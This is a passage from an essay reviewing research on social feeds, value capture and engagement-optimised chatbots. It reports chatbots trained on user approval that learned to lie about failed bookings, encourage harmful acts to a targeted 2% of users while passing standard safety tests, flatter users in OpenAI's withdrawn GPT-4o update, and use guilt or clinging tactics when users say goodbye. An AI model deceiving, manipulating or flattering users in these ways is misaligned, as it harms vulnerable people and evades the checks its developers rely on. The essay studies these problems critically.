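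How often this happens on feeds is uncertain. Nguyen's best evidence concerns the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied prospective students' online discussions and found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices, whereas students had previously weighed up schools with different missions. But a school's rank affects its graduates' jobs, so some students had practical reasons to follow it. Most people get no such practical benefit from likes. That may make likes easier to ignore, or it may mean that anyone who chases them has been captured more thoroughly.

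One objection is that people always get their values from somewhere else. Nguyen agrees, but says that in capture people don't adapt the value they borrow. By contrast, after a friend taught Nguyen to hear what was good in jazz, Nguyen developed a taste that differed from the friend's. Another objection is that people often agree to be captured, as when they buy a step counter because they know it will make them walk. Nguyen replies that a value can fit someone badly even if they chose it freely, and is undecided whether capture also violates autonomy. Nguyen doesn't think better metrics would solve the problem, because a number that has to mean the same thing for millions of people must leave out whatever is particular to each of them. A "photographic quality score" would therefore fail Marek in much the same way.

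Ridge (2021) raises a harder objection in *The Value of Value Capture*. Ridge points out that "wrong values" can mean inaccurate values or values that make a person's life go worse, and that an inaccurate value can make a life go better. For someone at high risk of alcoholism, an occasional glass of wine would be good, and no single glass is likely to do any harm. But the same reasoning applies every evening, and following it every evening could ruin them. They are better off believing, falsely, that they must never drink. An app that counts their sober time to the minute and awards chips at milestones can help them believe it. In this case, capture improves the person's life by replacing a subtle value with a crude one.

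Some features of feeds could work like this. Marek loses nothing by skipping photography one morning in January, but skipping it every morning that month might end the hobby, and a daily streak could keep him going. However, Ridge is defending scores that people adopt to hold themselves to something, whereas Marek's like count came with the app and keeps him photographing sunsets. Nguyen claims only that people tend to see the benefits of capture more clearly than its drawbacks, not that capture is always bad.

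### Time away from other things

Petra's feed could displace her singing just by being available after dinner, without persuading her that singing was pointless. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes how endless scrolling and autoplay remove natural stopping points, while irregularly timed notifications encourage people to keep checking.

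If this crowds out things that matter to people, their lives might improve when they leave. Experiments have given mixed results:

| Experiment | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Kuss | Left social media for seven days | Wellbeing and social connectedness rose |
| Hall and colleagues | Left for up to four weeks | No effect on wellbeing or loneliness |
| Vally and D'Souza | Left for a week | Life satisfaction fell and negative feelings rose |
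| Collis and Eggers | Cut use to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks | No effect on wellbeing or academic success |
| Schwarz and colleagues | Left Instagram for a week | Mood and self-esteem improved, but no more than in the control group |

The positive result comes from *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness* (Brown and Kuss, 2020), which compared 61 people before and after their week off but had no control group. That matters because people who kept using Instagram in the Instagram experiment improved too. *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?* reports the Hall and Vally experiments, and *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes the other two.

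Collis and Eggers came closest to measuring a goal by looking at academic success. The other researchers asked how people felt, which doesn't tell us whether anyone went back to a qualification they had given up. A week is also a short time for someone to resume an activity they had dropped, such as singing in a choir.

A small average effect could mask serious harm to a few people, as the Centre for Future Generations argues. If a feed lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation for one user in twenty and did nothing to the others, the average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, too small for most of these experiments to detect. A large benefit to one user in twenty could be missed in the same way, so a small average is not evidence of hidden harm in particular. The Centre also says that platforms have the detailed data needed to resolve the question and are withholding it.

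### Other people's lives

Many people find a vocation by seeing someone else do it. Recommender feeds make this easier, especially for people whose interests nobody nearby shares. For example, a feed might show Marek a group that makes prints on expired photographic paper. He might start going to its monthly meetings and still be going ten years later, long after he has stopped posting online. He would have got his purpose from a recommendation and would have no reason to regret it.

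*Mobile social media use and life satisfaction among adolescents* makes a similar case for teenagers, who are working out their identities and goals. Social media can give them contact, approval and a place to try out identities, all of which may add to their sense of meaning. Seeing how other people live can also make their own lives look worse. One form of this is "fear of missing out", the fear that others are having rewarding experiences without you, which fell during Brown and Kuss's week without social media.

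The best experimental evidence that people stay with what a feed introduces them to again comes from X, where Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following activists the algorithm had shown them. Following an activist is a much smaller step than becoming one, but the mechanism isn't specific to politics and could just as well keep a printmaker in touch with other printmakers.

### Scores on meaning-in-life questionnaires

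Other studies measure meaning directly, usually with the Meaning in Life Questionnaire. Its ten items produce two scores, one for the presence of meaning ("I understand my life's meaning") and one for the search for it ("I am looking for something that makes my life feel meaningful"). Researchers compare these scores with participants' self-reported use of social media, short videos or smartphones. These comparisons can show that meaning and use are correlated, but not which one affects the other.

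Low meaning could well cause heavy social media use. *On fear of missing out, social networks use disorder tendencies* raises both this possibility and the reverse: people who are still looking for meaning may use social media to make up for its absence, or heavy use may make meaning harder to find. Something else could also cause both. When Petra's son left home, she had more free time in the evenings and less sense of purpose, so her screen time would have risen as her score for meaning fell, even if neither had affected the other.

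Researchers often fit a statistical model that puts the variables in a causal order, but they have to choose the order themselves. The study of fear of missing out treats the search for meaning as an outcome of problematic use. The study of adolescents treats meaning as something that social media use affects and that in turn affects life satisfaction. *The relationship between social support and smartphone addiction among Chinese college students* treats meaning as something that changes how strongly other factors are related to addiction. All three arrangements are reasonable, and researchers can't tell from a correlation which is correct.

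The questionnaires can also overlap. The addiction scale used in *Short-form video addiction and psychological resilience* includes the statement "Watching short videos has become the most important activity in my life." Someone who agrees is reporting on what matters in their life as well as on addiction, so part of any correlation between the two scales may come from the wording.

People's reasons for using social media also seem to matter. According to *Meaning in Life Is Associated with Differing Motivations*, earlier research found that lonelier people were more likely to use it for connection and self-expression, while people more satisfied with their lives were more likely to use it for information, study, recognition and keeping up with others. These are also correlations, and loneliness is at least as likely to lead people to seek company online as to result from using social media.

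An experiment could separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning people to different feeds and giving them the questionnaire before and after. The feed and abstinence experiments described above measured wellbeing, mood and life satisfaction instead. Testing for an effect in the other direction would be much harder, because researchers can't randomly assign people to have less meaning in their lives.

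Petra's year might look like an improvement even in a good experiment of this kind, because her search score would have fallen between spring and December while her presence score rose.

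## How chatbots learn to hold users' attention

A chatbot can write several replies to the same message and send the one most likely to keep the user talking. In 2023, the company behind Chai, an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors or fictional characters, published a method for doing this.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with a small language model trained on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. They then trained a much smaller "reward model" to score replies. It was trained on the behaviour of Chai's users, so the company didn't have to pay people to rate replies. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, and another predicted whether the user would press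 a button to get a different reply.

Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest. Suppose a user writes that it has been a long day and they are going to bed soon. A reward model that predicts whether the conversation will continue would probably score "What made it so long?" higher than "Sleep well", which gives the user little reason to answer. The chatbot itself learns nothing from this, because the reward model only picks from the replies it writes.

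Irvine and colleagues tried three versions on new users for 30 days and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back a month later. One possible reason is that people ask for a new reply when they dislike the one they got, but may continue a conversation for many reasons, including annoyance. The trial measured only use, not whether the people who came back were glad they had, or whether their values or goals had changed.

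Meta has since described a much more elaborate process than the one behind Chai's 2023 chatbot, for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the goal as improving the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly how often people used the characters during a test week, and depth is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Meta compared versions in A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users get a new version while others keep the old one. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

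Meta based most of the training reward on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. It also trained models to predict whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help select replies for the chatbot to learn from. It decided against using the predictions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could too easily exploit their flaws. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups would give flattering replies higher scores.

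Meta optimised the twelfth version too hard. On conversations like those of real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But depth fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot used far more emojis. Meta then capped that rate at 65%, and engagement rose again with later versions. Meta corrected a poor prediction of engagement by checking it against real engagement, but that check wouldn't catch a version that people used more and regretted using.

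Meta's reinforcement learning rewards only the next reply, with the conversation up to that point held fixed, so at that stage it doesn't reward a strategy that takes months to change what a user wants. However, Meta also chose among versions by how people behaved over a week, which resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their short-sighted learners. Nie and colleagues list measures including needless refusals, preachiness, emojis and how well a character follows its instructions. None of them measures users' wellbeing, although Nie and colleagues say the product is about "entertainment, social connections and well-being".

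### Training on thumbs-ups

A thumbs-up measures approval rather than use, but it can also reward a chatbot for influencing the person who gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot would learn from such ratings. In repeated rounds, the chatbot talked to many users, who rated its replies, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The starting model, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

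All the users were simulated. Other language models played them and supplied the ratings, in four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, and even advise on how to go about it |
| Booking: the user wants a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not hearing about the error | To say it had made the booking, to talk the user out of travelling, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
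| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it, because the simulation made it a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics: the user's question gives away their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies, which is hard to believe of people talking about their addictions, since many would rather hear an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

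A simplified calculation shows why training on user approval can teach a chatbot to treat a small group of users differently. Take 1,000 users, of whom 980 approve only of sound advice and 20 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart gets all 1,000. It gains 20 thumbs-ups without losing any from the other 980 users, so training favours telling the groups apart if the conversation contains any clue to the difference. In the experiment the clue was a short description of the user. The descriptions of vulnerable users typically suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints and distinguished the users in other ways. A commercial chatbot may not have such a description, but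 it has the conversation and often a memory of earlier ones.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran them on the trained models, many scored about the same as before training. The model that had learned to target 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests, probably because a test question usually contains no sign that a vulnerable person is asking it, so the model answers as it would for the other 98%.

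Adding safety training did little to help. The researchers mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, but the chatbot still learned most of the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on them might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about having made a booking and started asking things like whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to detect.

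When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, even though the training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. Some passages included open proposals to manipulate or deceive the user, but these were framed as being for the user's benefit and contained very little explicit malice.

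The experiment assumed that some users approve of being encouraged to harm themselves and that their messages reveal this. How far its results apply to real chatbots depends on whether both assumptions hold. I expect some such people exist among the hundreds of millions who use chatbots, but it also matters how many there are and how clearly their messages identify them, and an experiment with simulated users can't measure either. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. When they trained over as many as ten exchanges at once, the training was unstable and the results were no more harmful than with one or two.

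Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, ran a partial follow-up with a slightly newer small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again simulated the users. After training on conversations with only benign users, the model was deceptive in 27.9% of test cases. When 10% of users were "biased" ones with unhealthy wishes, the rate was slightly higher, at 30.5% or 31.1% depending on the training method. With both methods, it was lower at 20% biased users than at 10%. They measured deception in general and didn't test whether the model picked out particular users to deceive.

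### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations added to the effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data, so we can't say how much of the flattery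 came from that data.

OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", although they were mostly worried about its tone. But the automated tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It relied on the users' reactions and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was concerned enough to change ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

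This is better evidence than a simulation provides that user feedback can push a deployed chatbot towards flattery. It is also a milder case than the targeting Williams and colleagues found. The April update flattered so many people that it was hard to miss. If it had flattered one user in fifty and given the rest sensible answers, the A/B tests might have looked just as good, and far fewer people would have had reason to complain.

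OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

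That last change might well reduce flattery, since people can enjoy a compliment at first but tire of compliments after a few months. But it also optimises the chatbot over a longer period, and a chatbot could produce lasting satisfaction by changing its users, as the system that converted Bob did.

### Replies to a goodbye

Unlike users of feeds, some chatbot users say goodbye before leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat data, and more often in longer ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the chatbot still has a chance to keep their attention.

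To see what companion apps do at that point, the researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps and ended each one with a goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation up to the farewell. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used some emotional tactic to keep the user there:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.AI: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%

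The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used tactics to keep users from leaving. Among the others, the most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included claiming to be hurt, hinting that the user would miss something, and describing the character physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

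| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

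All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. People stayed because they were curious or, with the more forceful replies, because they were annoyed enough to argue. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a tactic, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

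Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say was the most effective tactic, and people hardly minded it. A company that relies on complaints would learn that users object to the arm-grabbing, but it would keep the hint. In a single session, the hint made paid participants stay less than a minute and a half longer on average. It would take a much longer study to find out whether a companion that does this every night makes its user more attached or leaves them less time for activities such as a choir.

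We also can't tell from the audit why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it depends on what each app is for, since the one designed for wellness did none of it. Engagement training is an obvious possible cause, but Chai, which had published its method for training on engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps that did. Language models also learn from novels and scripts, in which people who are about to be left often plead. An app may therefore produce clinging characters without being trained to, and its owner may have no reason to remove them.

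### Romantic companions that won't let go

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, looked at what happens over months rather than minutes. They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, nearly all when they were between 18 and 25. Six had dated a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Thirteen of the 16 then shared chat excerpts in a diary study, which asked about moments such as a bedtime conversation.

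Many of the companions asked users to look after them. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him and wouldn't accept her answer. A third participant decided to delete her app after finishing an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

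In one of the worse cases, a character on Character.AI told a woman what to wear and, when she tried to end the relationship, threatened to kill himself. In another, a woman's AI companion picked quarrels and blocked her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to make them act in the product's interests instead of their own. The quarrel that ends at a paywall fits this definition well. The suicide threat is a less clear case, because another user had based that character on a mentally ill character in a book. The company could have prevented the threat, though nobody there may have wanted it.

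In an exchange that bears more directly on people's goals, a participant told her companion that she was the kind of person who gives up when things get hard. It answered that backing away isn't weakness and that each retreat was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust its judgement more and asked for it more often. If Petra had mentioned her accountancy qualification to a companion like this in September, it might have kindly reassured her that she could let it go. But the study didn't check whether the participant gave up anything she would otherwise have stuck at.

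The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had few participants, some of them had already posted about their relationships online, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Several were glad of their companions. One found it a relief to talk to a character who was autistic like him, and thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They also continued for more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who turn it romantic.

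### Testing a claim not to optimise for time spent

A company could train its chatbot for engagement and still truthfully say that it doesn't optimise for time spent. Chai's second reward model, for example, did not predict whether a conversation would continue, and it made conversations only 3.6% longer, but it raised the number of people returning after a month by almost a quarter. The first question for a company that denies optimising for time spent is therefore whether it also avoids optimising for return visits, subscriptions and messages sent.

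OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes part of how one company trained and tested a chatbot at one time. The rewards it describes include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It doesn't list time spent using the chatbot as a reward, but the list only gives examples. OpenAI also says its A/B tests look at "usage patterns", but doesn't explain which patterns or whether a drop in use would count against a new version.

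A full list of the reward signals and their weights would help but wouldn't be enough, because a company can train a chatbot without any reward for engagement and then release only the versions that people use most. Records of release decisions would be more informative, especially for versions that did better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose a new version helps people finish their tasks in half the time, so they open it less often. A company that regularly releases such versions is keeping its word, but one that regularly shelves them is optimising for engagement, whatever its training rewards contain.

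Outsiders can check some of this without the company's help, as De Freitas and colleagues did by saying goodbye to chatbots 1,200 times. This method shows how a chatbot behaves but not what caused the behaviour. To find the cause, a company could train two versions that differ only in whether they learn from user feedback, assign people to them at random, and let independent researchers compare the conversations. The researchers would need to compare how the versions treat different kinds of user, since an average across all users could hide how the 2% are treated.

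## What experiments show about chatbots and users' attachments and values

To find out whether a chatbot makes people attached to it or changes what they care about, researchers have to give people different chatbots at random and follow them for weeks. Measuring how long people keep talking isn't enough, because a reply can prolong a conversation without having either effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with 3,534 adults in the UK, using one chatbot that they could make friendlier or more businesslike by degrees. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions roughly a month later.

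### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues call the friendlier behaviour "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences, tells the user more about itself over time and signals that it is invested in the user. The simplest way to produce this behaviour is to describe it in the chatbot's instructions, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. The researchers instead altered the numbers inside the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. From thousands of paired examples, the researchers trained one more list, a "steering vector", which makes replies warmer when added to the model's own numbers and colder when subtracted:

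h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own numbers at one stage of processing, v is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. (Below, "warm" versions have a dose above zero and "cold" ones a dose below it.)

The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

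### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking (the pleasure people get from an experience) from wanting (the drive to seek it out or continue it). The two usually go together, but a gambler can enjoy the machines less every year and still want to play them just as much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

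| Measure (out of 100) | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Advantage shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) | No detectable change in the difference |
| Sad that conversations had ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
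| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The warm versions' advantage shrank partly because people tired of them and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. People who had talked to warm versions grew sadder about the conversations ending, even as they felt less understood. In the second trial, a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so the increase seems to depend on repeated contact.

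People who rate a warm chatbot after one conversation will overstate how much they will enjoy it in a month. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings after a month might therefore end up with a less warm one. But training it to increase return visits could make it warmer, because people may come back to a chatbot they enjoy less than they used to. The trials don't show whether people would do this unpaid, because the researchers paid them to keep coming back.

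The rise in sadness is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Most of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good and the statement about conversations being "finished" took on a different meaning. The difference in slope between the warm and cold versions was barely statistically significant.

A moderately warm chatbot, at a dose of 0.5, scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeming like a friend, and making people want AI companionship in future. People liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it, possibly because it displayed more emotion than they expected of a machine. The trials tested only five doses, so they can't locate the peak precisely, but it may be close to the warmth of chatbots already on sale. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found the median 2025 model about as warm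 as their own at a dose of 0.28. A company that keeps whichever version people use most could arrive at moderate warmth without intending to make anyone attached.

Raising the dose made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking could therefore come from flattery.

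The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and that they could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye, but warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at any other level of warmth. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation.

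### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness about endings went up or down over the month:

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% who liked the chatbot less but were sadder to finish as showing signs of dependency. This pattern was more common with warm versions. The researchers express the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

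number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm versions − risk with cold versions) = 23

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was about 9 points, or one more person in every 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

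The evidence for the first estimate is shaky. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase, which gave a p-value of 0.025. Testing for a change in either direction would double that to 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The evidence for the estimate of 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

"Dependency" is also a strong word for any fall in liking combined with any rise in sadness, which is what the main analysis counted. A user whose liking fell from 70 to 68 while her sadness rose from 20 to 22 would meet this definition, even if she never thought about the chatbot between sessions.

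### What a month of conversations did for wellbeing

The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups had the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, ±0.05), and the difference in their social health (0.04) was too small to distinguish from zero.

These scores combine questionnaires on general wellbeing, depression and anxiety, loneliness, and contact with family and friends. None was a meaning-in-life scale. A participant who found a new aim during the month, or gave one up, could have finished with the same scores as before.

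People who talked to the chatbot about their feelings for a month ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have taken up time that people could have used better, rather than harmed them. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed policy for a month were slightly better off, and those who discussed their feelings were about the same. But the people who talked to it once were in a separate trial, and nobody randomly assigned participants to one trial or the other.

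Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. This can be true even if Kirk and colleagues are right. Their main comparison is between two kinds of chatbot, so it would not show relief that both kinds gave equally. Relief straight after a conversation may also fade within a month. The chatbot's design matters too, since earlier trials of chatbots built for therapy have had good results, whereas Kirk and colleagues tested a general-purpose model that people used for emotional support.

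### Companion users who confide the most

Unlike users of Character.AI, the people in these trials hadn't chosen to take up an AI companion. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026.

Only 11.8% of participants said they used the app mainly for companionship, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Heavier use was generally associated with higher wellbeing. But people who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it more. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from the app,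 but the study found no evidence that chatbots made up for the lack of close relationships.

The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than this evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether confiding in a chatbot lowers wellbeing or unhappy people confide more. The second explanation is plausible, as they acknowledge. Where users disclosed a lot, 60.8% of conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and many of those users presumably had these troubles before they started using the app. The link between confiding and lower wellbeing also disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from how people described their relationship with the chatbot instead of from their stated main reason for using it.

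PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that followed people over time. Its results suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that using them may then make the loneliness worse, so both explanations may be partly right. But the analysis was exploratory, and more chatbot use did not lead to a later decline in social connection, a related measure.

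Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Like Kirk and colleagues, they asked nothing about purpose.

### Whether this amounts to attachment or addiction

In everyday speech, a person who is sad to lose a chatbot is attached to it. Psychologists usually set a higher bar. A review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports, uses the classic account, in which an attachment figure does four things for a person:

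- The person wants to stay close to it.
- The person turns to it for comfort when distressed.
- It gives the person a secure base from which to explore the world.
- Separation from it causes distress.

Addiction has its own criteria, such as losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm. Impram's team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. The review isn't exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct how it had selected the studies because the original search records no longer existed.

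By these standards, Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress fairly directly. They measured comfort-seeking in part, by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. They didn't report whether the chatbot gave anyone the confidence to try new things, and they couldn't say much about loss of control because they scheduled and paid for the conversations.

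According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some questionnaires meant to measure dependence on AI may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. An accountant who would struggle to finish the month's invoices without a chatbot and a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to one could get similar scores.

Whether the chatbot crowds out other priorities may be the most important of these criteria for someone's sense of purpose. Petra could stop going to choir because of late-night conversations with a chatbot even if she weren't attached to it in the psychologists' sense, and a deep attachment doesn't necessarily keep someone from rehearsals.

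### A neutral adviser and a brief change in priorities

Kirk and colleagues also found that a month with a warm version of the chatbot made people more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable giving with the chatbot, which bears more directly on values, but the researchers left those results for a separate paper.

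Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether chatbots could change people's values even when instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. They asked 200 American adults to write advice to strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live. Participants answered questions about their own values after each dilemma. The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. Before writing about the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text about the dilemma written by AI models.

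The questionnaire covered the same 19 Schwartz values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to re-rank feeds. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into one score:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

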